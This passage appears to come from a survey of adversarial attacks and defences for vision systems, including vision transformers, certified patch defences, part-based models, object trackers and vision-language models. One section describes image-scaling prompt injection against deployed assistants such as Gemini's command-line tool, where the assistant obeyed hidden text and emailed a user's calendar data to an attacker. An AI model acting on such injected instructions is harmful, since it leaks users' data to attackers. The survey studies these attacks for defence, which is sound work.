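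Wu and colleagues also designed an attack to move the activation map. It reduced an undefended network's accuracy to 10.8%, compared with 13.6% under ordinary PGD. They do not report testing this attack on their defended networks, the obvious adaptive test, so gradient masking remains possible.

### Choosing tokens with a yes or no

*Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers* (Akkaya, Jeeveswaran and colleagues, 2026) describes a transformer that can skip parts of the image. In each block, small convolutions first give every token information about its surroundings. A linear layer then selects or rejects each token. The selected tokens go through attention as usual, while the rest pass unchanged to the next block, where the model selects again. A term in the training loss sets the approximate share of tokens selected.

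With a target of 50%, the model needed 35% less computation than DeiT-S and was slightly more accurate on ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes. Without adversarial training, its average accuracy over 13 tests was 33.3%, compared with 26.3% for DeiT-S. One test used random noise, and most of the others used attacks of at most ten steps. The table shows three attacks with a budget of 8/255. APGD is a short version of an attack used in AutoAttack.

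| Model | No attack | One step, random start | APGD, ten steps | Momentum, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S | 80.9 | 21.9 | 8.9 | 0.9 |
| Token selection, 100% | 84.5 | 34.7 | 7.1 | 2.5 |
| Token selection, 50% | 81.9 | 24.9 | 15.2 | 3.1 |
| Token selection, 20% | 75.4 | 32.0 | 46.7 | 16.6 |

The APGD result in the last row is less impressive than it looks, because a single gradient step did more damage and the attack with momentum left only 16.6% accuracy. APGD must have missed adversarial examples for at least 30% of the images. This is a strong sign of gradient masking, and the yes-or-no choice of which tokens to keep is a likely cause. A small change in a pixel usually doesn't change that choice, so the gradient contains no information about how to make the model drop the object or keep a harmful background token.

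Akkaya and colleagues had solved the same problem in training by replacing the hard choice with a version that lets gradients through, but their attacks did not use this replacement. An adaptive attack that used it, with more steps and several starting points, would better show whether skipping tokens protects the model at all.

### Letting many partial views vote

In a model that chooses tokens or moves its attention, the attacked pixels influence which parts of the image the model uses. A defender can remove this influence by using the same set of partial views for every image. If a patch can appear in only a few of these views, it can change only the predictions made from them.

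Suppose an image is 12 pixels wide. The defender makes 12 copies, each showing only a two-pixel-wide strip that starts at a different column, with the last strip wrapping around to the left edge. A classifier labels each copy, and the most common label wins. An attacker's patch two pixels wide appears in at most three strips. If nine copies vote "stop sign", two vote "speed limit" and one votes for something else, the attacker can at most turn three "stop sign" votes into "speed limit" votes. "Stop sign" still wins by six to five. If the original vote had been eight to three, the same attack could have reversed it.

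In general, with strips of width $b$, a patch of width $m$ can affect at most $\Delta=m+b-1$ votes. The label is certain to survive if

$$n_{\text{first}}>n_{\text{second}}+2\Delta,$$

where $n_{\text{first}}$ and $n_{\text{second}}$ are the vote counts of the two leading labels. The factor of two is there because each changed vote takes one from the leader and gives one to its rival. The guarantee holds for any patch of that size, including one from an attacker who knows everything about the defence. It does not depend on whether any attack finds the right gradients, so gradient masking cannot inflate it. Certified accuracy is the share of images for which the winning label is both correct and guaranteed.

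### Transformers that skip the hidden part

*Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2021) applied this vote to ImageNet with strips 19 pixels wide. A patch of 32 × 32 pixels, or 2% of the image, can affect 50 of the 224 votes, so the top label must lead by more than 100 votes.

A convolutional network has to process the blank area around each strip, but a transformer can leave it out. Salman and colleagues gave each token a code for its position and dropped every token that was fully hidden. A strip 19 pixels wide usually touches two of the 14 columns of tokens, so the transformer processes about 28 image tokens instead of 196. The table compares models of similar size with the same strips. Accuracy is in percent, and time is for 1,024 images.

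| Classifier | Accuracy with voting | Certified, 1% patch | Certified, 2% patch | Certified, 3% patch | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 51.5 | 22.8 | 18.3 | 15.3 | 149.5 |
| ViT-S | 63.5 | 36.8 | 31.6 | 27.9 | 14.0 |
| Wide ResNet-101 | 61.4 | 33.3 | 28.1 | 24.1 | 694.5 |
| ViT-B | 69.3 | 43.8 | 38.3 | 34.3 | 31.5 |

Against a 2% patch, the transformers lead by 10 to 13 points. ViT-S also classifies ordinary images better than ResNet-50, but only by about 4 points (79.9% against 76.1%), so this is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The results are some of the clearest evidence in favour of attention. A transformer that is easy to fool when a patch is among its tokens can still be unusually good at classifying an image when most of the tokens are missing.

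The vote still lowers accuracy and slows classification. An undefended ViT-B is 81.8% accurate and takes about one second for the same images. Salman and colleagues widened the strips to 37 pixels, which raised ViT-B's accuracy to 73.2% and barely changed its certified accuracy. Using only every tenth strip reduced the time to 3.2 seconds, with 68.3% accuracy and 36.9% certified accuracy against a 2% patch.

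### Hiding a little instead of showing a little

A strip shows less than a tenth of the image, whereas a defence called PatchCleanser keeps most of the image visible and hides one or two small squares at a time. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) reports that PatchCleanser reached 83.9% accuracy on clean ImageNet images and 62.1% certified accuracy against a 2% patch, far above the smoothed ViT-B.

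PatchCleanser uses a fixed grid of masks, arranged so that at least one completely covers the attacker's patch wherever it is. It certifies an image if the classifier gives the right label under every pair of masks. If mask 7 covers the patch in such an image, the label is right whichever second mask is added. If the patch is still visible under mask 3, it may produce a wrong label, but adding mask 7 restores the right one. The defence accepts a minority label only if it stays the same under every second mask, so it rejects the wrong label and keeps the right one.

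*Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) uses 36 masks. Certifying an image requires a correct prediction under each mask and each of the 630 pairs of masks, or 666 predictions in total. Against a patch covering 2.4% of the image, a ResNet-50 that was 99.2% accurate on German traffic signs had a certified accuracy of only 4.8%. Tests on a smaller network revealed the reason, as a mask over the centre hid the digits on speed limit signs and the defence could not certify any of the 651 in the test.

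Saxena and colleagues then trained the ResNet-50 on signs covered by random pairs of the same masks, with extra weight on the centre. Certified accuracy rose to 60.0%, while defended accuracy on clean images fell from 96.1% to 93.7%. The defended network was 85.7% accurate against actual patches, but those patches targeted the network without its defence, so only the 60.0% figure holds against an attacker who adapts to the defence. The gain shows how much a masking defence depends on the classifier's ability to recognise partly hidden objects.

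Checking every pair is slow. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses a single round of masks that covers every possible patch position $k$ times, and reports certified accuracy up to 13.4% higher than PatchCleanser's. If the predictions disagree, the defence returns a label that appears exactly $k$ times, since $k$ masks should have removed the patch. However, an attacker who controls the other predictions might make a wrong label appear exactly $k$ times too. PatchCleanser uses its second round to settle such cases, so CertMask's guarantee seems less secure.

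Transformers remain the usual classifiers for these defences. *MRCert* (2026) uses one, as does *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025), which guarantees only that the right label stays among the model's top few. *PatchDEMUX* (Jacob, Xiang and Mittal, 2025) extends certification to photographs with several labels by treating each label as a separate yes-or-no question. A system could then guarantee that it reports a pedestrian somewhere in the image, but not that it reports the correct location.

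### Guarantees for object detectors

*DetectorGuard* (2021) introduced the first defence with a provable guarantee against patches that hide objects from a detector. It uses a certified classifier to find regions that seem to contain an object, then checks whether the boxes from an ordinary detector cover them. A region without a box is a sign that a patch has hidden an object. On three standard datasets, the defence performed nearly as well on clean images as the best detectors of the time.

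*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) recovers objects that a patch has hidden from the detector. It draws lines across the image, masks each side of each line in turn, and runs an ordinary detector on each masked version. If a line passes between the patch and a pedestrian, one version contains the whole pedestrian and none of the patch. If the patch is on the pedestrian, some versions show part of the body without the patch, and the detector has to recognize the person from that part. The defence then pools the boxes and removes duplicates. It does not require knowing the patch's size, shape or position, and for some objects it can certify that no patch within the threat model will hide them.

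Both guarantees cover only attacks that hide objects. To hide a pedestrian from ObjectSeeker, an attacker has to defeat every version of the image in which the detector could find the person, whereas a phantom pedestrian may need to appear in only one version. Pooling boxes from many partial views could therefore make phantoms easier to create, much as a car's memory for traffic signs does.

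## Parts, modules and multi-stage systems

PatchCleanser and similar defences need a classifier that can recognize an object from whatever the masks leave visible. Some models recognize objects by first finding their parts, such as a dog's head, body and tail. In *Part-Based Models Improve Adversarial Robustness*, Sitawarin, Pongmala and colleagues (2022) found that such models kept up to 17 percentage points more accuracy under AutoAttack than a plain classifier with similar clean accuracy. In *PartImageNet++ Dataset*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured a gain of about one point on the full ImageNet dataset.

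Other systems consist of separate programs that run in sequence, such as a detector followed by a tracker. A later program can tolerate an earlier one's errors, or rely on them and make them worse. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes a tracker that does both. An attacker has to hide a car for 60 frames in a row before the tracker stops tracking it, but three well-chosen false boxes are nearly always enough to send the tracker's estimate of the car's path in the wrong direction.

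### From a map of parts to a label

Sitawarin and colleagues' model has two stages. A segmenter with a ResNet-50 backbone labels each pixel as a particular part, such as a bird's head, or as background. A tiny classifier then predicts the object's class from the resulting map of labels alone. One version shrinks the map to a 4 × 4 grid. Another reduces each part to a soft bounding box described by five numbers: a score, two coordinates for the centre and two measures of spread.

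Gradients pass through every step, so the researchers could train both stages together adversarially. For each adversarial example $x^*$, computed from the classification loss alone, they adjusted the weights to lower

$$(1-c)\,L_{\text{class}}(x^*)+c\,L_{\text{parts}}(x^*),$$

where $L_{\text{parts}}$ measures errors in the map and $c$ sets its importance. With $c=0$, the model keeps its two stages but learns nothing from the part labels, which separates the effect of the structure from that of the labels.

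The table gives accuracy in percent on Part-ImageNet, a set of about 24,000 ImageNet photographs grouped into 11 broad classes such as "reptile". The attack budget was 8/255. The part models have 26.7 million parameters and the plain ResNet-50 has 25.6 million.

| Model | Part labels | No attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | No | 74.7 | 37.7 |
| Grid of parts | No | 76.9 | 39.6 |
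| Grid of parts | Yes | 85.6 | 39.4 |
| Boxes around parts | No | 78.1 | 39.9 |
| Boxes around parts | Yes | 86.5 | 39.2 |

The structure raised robust accuracy by about two points. The labels did not raise it further, but they improved accuracy on clean images by 8 to 9 points.

Better clean accuracy can still help with robustness, because a designer can trade some of it for robustness. TRADES, a form of adversarial training, has a setting that controls this trade-off. When Sitawarin and colleagues used it to train models with about 91% clean accuracy, ResNet-50 scored 7.7% under AutoAttack and the model with boxes scored 24.1%, a gap of 16 points in a range where ResNet-50 has hardly any robustness. At 83.4% clean accuracy, ResNet-50 scored 31.2% and the grid model 38.0%, a gap of about seven points. The paper reports no TRADES results for part models without labels, so it is unclear how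 much of the seven-point gap comes from labels and how much from structure.

In another version, the classifier shares features with the segmenter but never receives its finished map. With suitable settings, this version scored 85.7% on clean images and 39.4% under AutoAttack, both within 0.1 points of the grid model. This suggests that learning to find parts improves the features, whether or not the classifier then uses the parts.

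### Attacking the segmenter

Recognizing parts is no defence without adversarial training. When Sitawarin and colleagues trained both part models and a ResNet-50 only on clean images, all three fell to 0% accuracy under AutoAttack.

The adversarially trained models remained robust to attacks aimed at their first stage, and gradient masking is unlikely to be the reason. Adding the segmentation loss to the attacker's objective weakened PGD. A two-step attack, which first sought a false part map and then attacked the class label from there, sometimes slightly outperformed PGD but never AutoAttack. Accuracy also fell below 2% when the perturbation budget rose to 32/255, as expected if the gradients are useful.

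The classifier's only input is the map from the first stage, so a sufficiently wrong map produces a wrong label. Any redundancy is within the map, because the attacker may have to change several parts. In the examples Sitawarin and colleagues showed, successful attacks gave most of the object's pixels the wrong part label but left the outlines of the parts intact.

Giving the classifier the image along with the segmenter's map did not help. Clean accuracy dropped from 85.6% to 82.6% or less, and robust accuracy stayed between 37.7% and 39.5%. Sitawarin and colleagues had expected this, reasoning that an attacker could bypass the robust segmenter and influence the small classifier directly. The lower clean accuracy suggests that the model was also harder to train.

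### What the part labels cost

Outlining parts by hand is slow, but rougher labels worked nearly as well. The grid model scored 84.9% on clean images and 39.8% under AutoAttack when only 2,000 of 20,000 images were labeled by hand and another segmentation network labeled the rest. Boxes around the parts gave 84.1% and 39.7%. Even outlines of whole objects gave 83.5% and 39.2%, so most of the benefit came from showing the network where the object was rather than from dividing it into parts.

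For the test on all of ImageNet, 50 annotators spent about 8,000 hours outlining parts. The dataset has 100 labelled images for each of the 1,000 classes, including 90 classes whose labels came from an earlier dataset. A segmentation network then labelled the parts in the remaining training images. Li, Liu and colleagues used the labels to train MPM, a ResNet-50 with small extra layers that predict parts during training. They discarded these layers afterwards, leaving an ordinary classifier. The table gives accuracy in percent after adversarial training at 4/255.

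| Model | Parameters (millions) | No attack | AutoAttack, 4/255 | AutoAttack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ResNet-50 | 25.6 | 67.1 | 38.1 | 12.6 |
| MPM | 25.6 | 67.8 | 39.1 | 13.6 |
| Two-stage part model | 60.9 | 67.3 | 38.7 | 13.0 |

The two-stage model, which bases its prediction on a map of parts, was no more robust than MPM despite having more than twice as many parameters. The benefit of the labels also depended on design details. Three other ways of attaching the extra layers gave accuracies of 36.9% to 37.1% at 4/255, lower than the plain network's. Using only the hand-made labels gave 33.0%, perhaps because the network overfitted to the images that had them.

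MPM improved somewhat more against perturbations not used in training, from 21.6% to 24.3% under an ℓ2 limit. The results may be modest because many ImageNet classes have the same parts. For example, a head, four legs and a tail help to distinguish a dog from a snake, but not one breed of dog from another.

*Feature Averaging* (2024) argues from theory and experiments that more detailed labels can make a classifier more robust.

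### Rules about how parts connect

Structure seems to matter more in ROCK, a model that Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Recognizing Object by Components with Human Prior Knowledge Enhances Adversarial Robustness*, built around hand-written rules. ROCK first segments the image into parts. For each part, it keeps only the largest connected area and ignores stray patches elsewhere. It then checks which parts touch. A bird's head, for instance, should connect to its torso. The score for class $c$ is

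$$S_c=\frac{\sum_r N_r\,m_r\,P_r}{\sum_r N_r},$$

where $m_r$ is 1 if the image satisfies rule $r$ and 0 otherwise, $P_r$ is the model's total confidence over the pixels of the two parts, and $N_r$ is the number of times the connection occurs in the training images.

Suppose "bird" has two rules, one for a head joined to a torso, seen 90 times in training, and one for a torso joined to a wing, seen 10 times. If both connections are detected with a confidence of 50, the score is 50. Detaching the wing lowers the score only to 45, but detaching the head lowers it to 5. An attacker therefore has to break the common connections or raise the score of another class.

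Because $m_r$ is either 0 or 1, it has no useful gradient. Li, Wang and colleagues therefore designed five adaptive attacks, four to corrupt the segmentation and a fifth to attack every part of the score except the connection test. They also ran AutoAttack with gradients from the strongest of the five.

Without adversarial training, ROCK scored 23.3% under AutoAttack at 1/255 on a ten-class dataset, compared with 3.9% for a plain classifier with the same backbone. At 2/255, the scores were 5.7% and 0%. With the strongest adversarial training tested, ROCK scored 31.7% at 8/255 and the plain classifier 25.1%.

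Li, Wang and colleagues also added the components one at a time. The table gives accuracy under 40-step PGD or the strongest adaptive attack at 1/255, without adversarial training.

| Model | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|
| Plain classifier, same backbone | 5.4 |
| Labels each pixel with an object | 14.4 |
| Labels each pixel with a part | 19.4 |
| Connection rules added | 27.5 |
| Rules weighted by frequency | 28.2 |

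The rules added about eight points, compared with five from dividing objects into parts. But the rules also block gradients, so their contribution is the least certain part of the gain. *PartImageNet++ Dataset*, which shares two authors with the ROCK paper, warns that ROCK's robustness may have been overestimated because of the blocked gradients. The reported figure for ROCK is the lowest average among the five attacks, not the share of images that withstood all five.

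### Compositional networks against patches

Compositional networks don't need part labels, because their parts are clusters of similar features. Cosgrove, Kortylewski and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Out of the Box*, tested them against adversarial patches. The network keeps the backbone of a VGG16 classifier but replaces its final layers with a model of which features to expect at each position on an object. A second model describes features that could belong to anything covering the object. In simplified form, the probability of the features $f_i$ for class $y$ is

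$$\prod_i p(f_i\mid y)^{z_i}\;p(f_i\mid \text{cover})^{1-z_i},$$

where $z_i$ is 1 if the network treats position $i$ as part of the object and 0 if it treats it as covered. Without the second model, a few very unlikely features could ruin the score of the correct class. With it, the network can treat those positions as covered, which limits the damage. A patch can still raise the score of a wrong class by imitating one of that class's parts in the right place.

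The table shows how often attacks succeeded on a dataset of photographed objects, with patches covering up to 10% of the image. The texture attack cuts patches from a prepared collection and learns where to place them. The random search changes both the patch's pixels and its position.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Texture attack, one patch (%) | Texture attack, four patches (%) | Random search, one patch (%) |
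|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 98.8 | 91.6 | 95.4 | 99.6 |
| VGG16, adversarially trained | 96.0 | 34.2 | 79.5 | 75.4 |
| Compositional network | 98.2 | 7.8 | 24.9 | 18.0 |

These gains come from the structure, not from extra labels. However, the adversarially trained network was trained on a weaker patch attack than the two used in the test. Cosgrove and colleagues also ran only black-box attacks, although their compositional layers are differentiable and would allow a white-box attack. An adaptive attacker could use the gradients to design a patch that the network classifies as part of an object from another class instead of as an occluder.

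On German traffic signs, the compositional network was 61.7% accurate, compared with 95.2% for VGG16, because it confused signs that differ only in their digits. Fine-tuning its features raised this to 75.9%. Cosgrove and colleagues reached 93.0% by putting an ordinary network in front, which gives the final answer whenever its confidence is at least 0.95. The texture attack succeeded 64.4% of the time against this combined system, compared with 23.7% against the original compositional network.

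This arrangement makes an attack easier because the attacker only has to make the ordinary network confidently wrong, and the compositional network then never processes the image. If the system required the two networks to agree, the attacker would have to fool both, but the system would also give no answer more often. Sitawarin and colleagues mention an earlier defence of this kind, which checks whether the parts in an image match the predicted label, but note that its creators did not test it against an adaptive attack.

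### Hiding a car from a tracker

A self-driving car usually passes the detector's output to a tracker, which links detections of the same object across video frames to estimate where the object is going. The tracker in Jia and colleagues' experiments uses a Kalman filter to predict each object's next position from its estimated position and velocity. The tracker then matches the prediction to the new box that overlaps it best and corrects its estimate towards that box.

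Two thresholds protect the tracker from occasional errors. At 30 frames per second, one recommended setting starts a new track after an object has appeared in 6 frames and deletes a track after 60 frames without a match. An attacker therefore has to fool the detector for about 6 frames to create a phantom car and for 60 frames to erase a real one.

Jia and colleagues conclude that an attack that hides objects must succeed on more than 98% of frames, because fooling 59 frames out of 60 is not enough. Even an attack with a 98.3% success rate would fool 60 independent frames in a row only 36% of the time.

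The detector and the tracker thus provide real redundancy against hiding, much as memory does in commercial sign recognition, because the tracker retains evidence from earlier frames that the attacker can no longer change.

### Hijacking the track

The same reliance on earlier frames lets a brief attack have lasting effects. Jia and colleagues' attack puts a patch on the target car that makes the detector replace the true box with a similar one slightly to the side. The false box is close enough that the tracker matches it to the same car and estimates that the car is moving sideways.

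Suppose a car's box is 100 pixels wide and stays still, and the tracker accepts any match with an overlap of at least 0.3. A false box shifted 40 pixels to the right overlaps the old position by 60/140, or 0.43, so the tracker accepts it. If the tracker gives the new box full weight, it estimates a speed of 40 pixels per frame and predicts that the car will next be 80 pixels from its true position. Even if the attack stops now, the true box overlaps the prediction by only 20/180, or 0.11, so the tracker treats the real car as a new object. In practice, one false box may not move the estimate far enough, and the attacker then has to fool another frame or two.

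With the recommended settings, the false track can last for two seconds. A parked car might seem to pull out into the road, causing an emergency stop. The system also has no track for the real car until the detector has found it in enough frames to start a new one, which takes about 0.2 seconds.

Jia and colleagues tested the attack on 20 driving videos with YOLOv3 as the detector. When they fooled three frames in a row, hijacking succeeded nearly 100% of the time, while an attack that only hid the car succeeded at most 25% of the time. Fooling a single frame was enough in 30% or 50% of cases, depending on the tracker's settings. The attacks were digital, and they chose the videos by hand to suit the two scenarios. They counted an attack as successful if the tracker could no longer match the real car to an existing track, which does not necessarily mean a crash. *ControlLoc* (2024) presents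 a physical version of this kind of attack.

A tracker can tolerate a missing box because its own prediction fills the gap, but it needs other evidence of where the car is to reject a plausible false box. Another sensor might supply that evidence if the same patch doesn't fool it too.

### From wrong boxes to wrong driving

Attacks that look severe in a detector's scores may have no effect on driving. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) tested representative object-hiding attacks on a complete driving system whose actions affected its later inputs. None caused a collision or a traffic violation. Designing the attacks around the whole system made them much more effective.

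Ordinary testing may miss such attacks. *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (2023) describes a system with a detector, a tracker and a planner, tuned so that 100 random samples of the detector's typical errors caused no collisions in any scenario. Random errors rarely combine in the most harmful way, but an attacker can search for that combination. This system's tracker also confirms an object after a single detection, so a false object needs to be detected in only one frame to reach the planner.

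*Adversarial Tracking* (2026) likewise argues for measuring attacks by their effect on tracks. Some trackers use publicly available detectors such as YOLO, and perturbations made for those detectors may transfer to the whole system, breaking real tracks into pieces and creating false ones.

### A weakness in resizing

Most classifiers and detectors shrink a photograph before processing it. The resizing step has no trained weights, but an attacker can exploit it by altering a photograph so that it looks normal at full size and turns into a different picture when shrunk. *Seeing is Not Believing* (2019) introduced this attack and used it to make the cloud image services of Microsoft Azure, Aliyun, Baidu and Tencent misclassify images.

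*Adversarial Preprocessing* (Quiring, Klein and colleagues, 2020) traced the cause to the small number of pixels that some resizing methods use. Suppose a system shrinks an image from 1,120 to 224 pixels on each side by copying the nearest pixel. It keeps only one pixel in every 25. An attacker can put a picture of a dog into that 4% while the other 96% still show a cat. Common methods that blend neighbouring pixels can also give most of the weight to a small share of the pixels.

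For a source image $S$ and a target picture $T$, the attacker looks for the smallest change $\Delta$ that gives the desired result after resizing:

$$\min_\Delta \|\Delta\|_2^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\mathrm{scale}(S+\Delta)-T\|_\infty\le\epsilon .$$

Here $\epsilon$ limits how far the resized image may differ from the target, not how much the attacker may change the original. The attacker needs to know the resizing method and the final size, but nothing about the model.

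An attacker needs to control only the resizing step, because every later stage receives only the small image. Adversarial training doesn't help, because the small image can be an ordinary picture of a dog, which a robust classifier will correctly label as a dog. Plain classifiers resize images too, so this weakness does not make detectors or attention models more vulnerable than classifiers.

Unlike most attacks on neural networks, image-scaling attacks have a cause that researchers can analyse exactly. If a resizing method gives similar weight to all the pixels, the attacker must change so many that the alteration becomes visible. For other methods, Quiring and colleagues developed a defence that cleans the pixels the method relies on, which also stopped attackers who knew about it. Later, in *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*, Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023)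 reliably detected attacks that replaced the whole resized image, even when the attacker adapted to the detection method.

### Resizing attacks on deployed assistants

Systems built around recent AI assistants may still shrink large images before the model receives them. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) describes images containing written instructions that become visible only after resizing. The security company used one against Google's Gemini command-line tool, configured to let the assistant use other software without asking the user. The assistant followed the hidden instructions and emailed data from the user's calendar to the attacker. Similar attacks worked on Gemini's web interface, Google Assistant and other products.

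Later attacks automated the search for such images. *Chameleon* (2025) reports a success rate of 84.5% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with an average of 32.1% for attacks that did not adapt to the model's responses. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, report an average success rate of 58.75% across four commercial models on 300 cases.

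Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploaded images instead of shrinking them, or at least showing the user the version the model receives. Its strongest recommendation is to require the user's explicit confirmation before text in an image can trigger a sensitive action. An attacker who controls the resized image would then also need the user to confirm the action.

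## Vision-language models that describe images and point to objects

Vision-language models combine an image encoder with a language model and answer in text. The assistants that followed hidden instructions in resized images are models of this kind. Many can also point to things by writing the coordinates of a box or a place to click. Their robustness seems to depend heavily on the encoder, much as a detector's depends on its backbone. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, found that adversarial training of these models helped only when the image encoder was already robust.

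### From pixels to words

The encoder, usually a vision transformer such as CLIP's, turns a picture into a few hundred tokens. In LLaVA, an open model that researchers often attack, a small projection network converts these into the kind of token the language model uses for words, and the language model attends to both. OpenFlamingo, another open model, has separate attention layers in which the text supplies the queries and the image supplies the keys and values. Both models write one text token at a time, so the probability of an answer $y$ to a prompt $q$ about an image $x$ is

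$$p(y\mid x,q)=\prod_{l}p(y_l\mid y_{<l},x,q),$$

where $y_{<l}$ is the text written so far.

The language model has no access to the picture except through the encoder's output, so a perturbation must change that output to have any effect. An attacker can aim at the encoder alone by maximizing

$$\|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi(x)\|_2^2 ,$$

where $\phi$ is the encoder. This attack requires neither the language model nor the question, and one altered image can spoil the answers to many questions. But it gives the attacker no control over what the model writes instead. An attacker who has the whole model can lower the probability of the right answer or raise that of a chosen one, following the gradient back through the language model and the encoder to the pixels.

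In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, Schlarmann and Hein (2023) made small changes to images to corrupt OpenFlamingo's captions. They scored the captions with CIDEr, which measures how many word sequences a caption shares with human captions. The worst score is 0, and good models can exceed 100. Changing each pixel by at most 1/255 of its range lowered OpenFlamingo's score on COCO from 84.0 to 9.6. At 4/255 the score was 1.7, below the 3.0 for human captions randomly assigned to the wrong images.

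They also made the model caption ordinary photographs "Please reset your password". This worked for 52% of images at 1/255 and for all of them at 4/255. Attacks on the question-answering models of 2017 had mostly failed when the target answer did not suit the question, but a model that writes free text can produce a sentence unrelated to the picture. A longer false caption about vaccination worked only 4% of the time at 1/255 and 84% of the time at 4/255. Those attacks ran for 500 steps, and longer ones would probably have succeeded more often. In a smaller test at 1/255, targeted success rose from 12% after 100 steps to 83% after 5,000.

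### Replacing the encoder

If an attack reaches the language model through the image encoder, a robust encoder should protect every model built on it. An earlier method, TeCoA, adversarially trained CLIP's encoder to classify ImageNet pictures. Its loss depends only on the direction of the encoder's output vector, so the vector's length can drift during training. A language model connected to the original CLIP also uses the length, so its answers get worse when TeCoA's encoder replaces the original.

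Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, avoided this problem with a method called FARE, which needs no labels. It trains a new encoder $\phi$ to lower

$$\max_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\|\phi(z)-\phi_{\text{org}}(x)\|_2^2 ,$$

where $\phi_{\text{org}}$ is the original encoder. The new encoder thus learns to give an attacked image $z$ the features that the original gave the clean image $x$. Clean images also keep roughly their old features, so a designer can put the new encoder into a finished model without retraining anything else. The training takes two passes through ImageNet, about 0.2% of the computation that went into CLIP.

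An attack at 4/255 reduced LLaVA's caption score on COCO from 115.5 to 3.1 with the original encoder, from 102.4 to 40.9 with FARE, and from 88.3 to 35.3 with TeCoA. On one set of questions, TeCoA was slightly more accurate than FARE under attack (31.7% compared with 30.5%), but FARE was more accurate on the clean images.

### Adversarial training needs a robust encoder

Malik and colleagues built versions of LLaVA-1.5 around different encoders and attacked each on 500 images from each of six datasets. Their two main attacks both had a budget of 8/255. The simpler one ran 100 steps against a single reference answer. The stronger one, an ensemble, used several reference answers and then attacked the surviving images again at higher numerical precision. The table gives average CIDEr scores for captions and average accuracy in percent for questions.

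| Encoder and training | Captions, no attack | Captions, simple attack | Captions, ensemble | Questions, no attack | Questions, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100.3 | 5.1 | 1.1 | 54.5 | 0 |
| FARE | 87.6 | 39.0 | 13.0 | 48.5 | 14.2 |
| ViT-B, adversarially trained on ImageNet | 54.3 | 20.3 | 7.3 | 36.6 | 10.1 |
| AdvXL-G | 85.7 | 56.3 | 34.4 | 45.8 | 22.4 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.1 | 64.1 | 41.6 | 51.9 | 25.9 |
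| CLIP, adversarial training of LLaVA | 54.8 | – | 0 | 36.5 | 0 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, adversarial training of LLaVA | 92.1 | 65.3 | 43.5 | 49.4 | 30.2 |

AdvXLCLIP-L had adversarial training on a huge collection of captioned web images. AdvXL-G, a larger encoder, had the same kind of training, followed by adversarial training on ImageNet. AdvXLCLIP-L did better on every measure, which suggests that learning from captions matters more than size. FARE's caption score was three times as high under the simple attack as under the ensemble.

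Malik and colleagues attribute FARE's lower scores to the constraint that keeps its features close to CLIP's original ones. That may be part of the reason, but FARE also had far less adversarial training than AdvXLCLIP-L. Testing an encoder with FARE's constraint and as much adversarial training as AdvXLCLIP-L would separate the two explanations.

The last two rows give results for training LLaVA itself on adversarial images, computed with three steps of PGD at 4/255. With ordinary CLIP as the encoder, this training nearly halved the caption score on clean images and gave no protection against the ensemble. With the robust encoder, it raised accuracy on attacked questions by more than four points but slightly lowered performance on clean images.

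By default, this training changed the projection and the language model but not the encoder. If the run with ordinary CLIP used the same default, that would explain its failure, because the later parts had to recover the right answer from features the attack had already corrupted. Changing the robust encoder as well lowered the caption score under the ensemble from 43.5 to 35.1. Li, Chen and Hu had similarly found that detectors were most robust when they started from a robust backbone and changed it only slowly. But their detectors gained some robustness even when they started from an ordinary backbone, probably because adversarial training could change the backbone too.

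In another experiment, Malik and colleagues also found much of the damage in the image features. They added random noise to attacked images before ordinary CLIP processed them. The cosine similarity between the features of attacked and clean images rose from 0.53 to 0.71, and LLaVA recovered much of its performance. The noise still helped when the attacker averaged gradients over many noisy copies, but Malik and colleagues acknowledge that it does not protect against a fully adaptive white-box attack.

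### Attention that barely responds to the image

In *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested which parts of a robust encoder make it robust by replacing the parts of ordinary CLIP, one after another, with FARE's. On Caltech256, a set of everyday photographs, replacing only the first layer, which turns pixels into tokens, raised accuracy under attack at 4/255 from 0% to 55.0%. Also replacing the attention part of the first transformer block raised it to 80.7%, and replacing the remaining parts added little.

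FARE's first layer responds less than CLIP's to fine detail, and its first attention layer hardly responds to the picture. Nie and colleagues compared the attention layer's output for a plain white image with its output for 500 random images, and found an average cosine similarity of 0.95 in FARE and 0.37 in CLIP. In FARE, much of the attention goes to blank or bright background regions. Because the attention layer's output is nearly the same for every image, an attacker has little influence over it. The picture still reaches the later layers through the tokens to which each block adds its attention output.

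Nie and colleagues used Shapley values to estimate how much each head in FARE's first attention layer contributes to robustness. The method comes from game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among its members. Let $H$ be the set of $n$ heads and $v(S)$ the accuracy on attacked images when only the heads in $S$ are active. The value of head $h$ is

$$\psi_h=\sum_{S\subseteq H\setminus\{h\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{h\})-v(S)\big],$$

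which is the average gain from adding $h$, over every order in which the heads could be switched on.

Suppose a layer has two heads, and accuracy is 20% with neither active, 50% with only A, 40% with only B and 60% with both. Adding A raises accuracy by 30 points if it comes first and 20 if it comes second, so its value is the average, 25. B's value is 15, and the two values add up to the total gain of 40.

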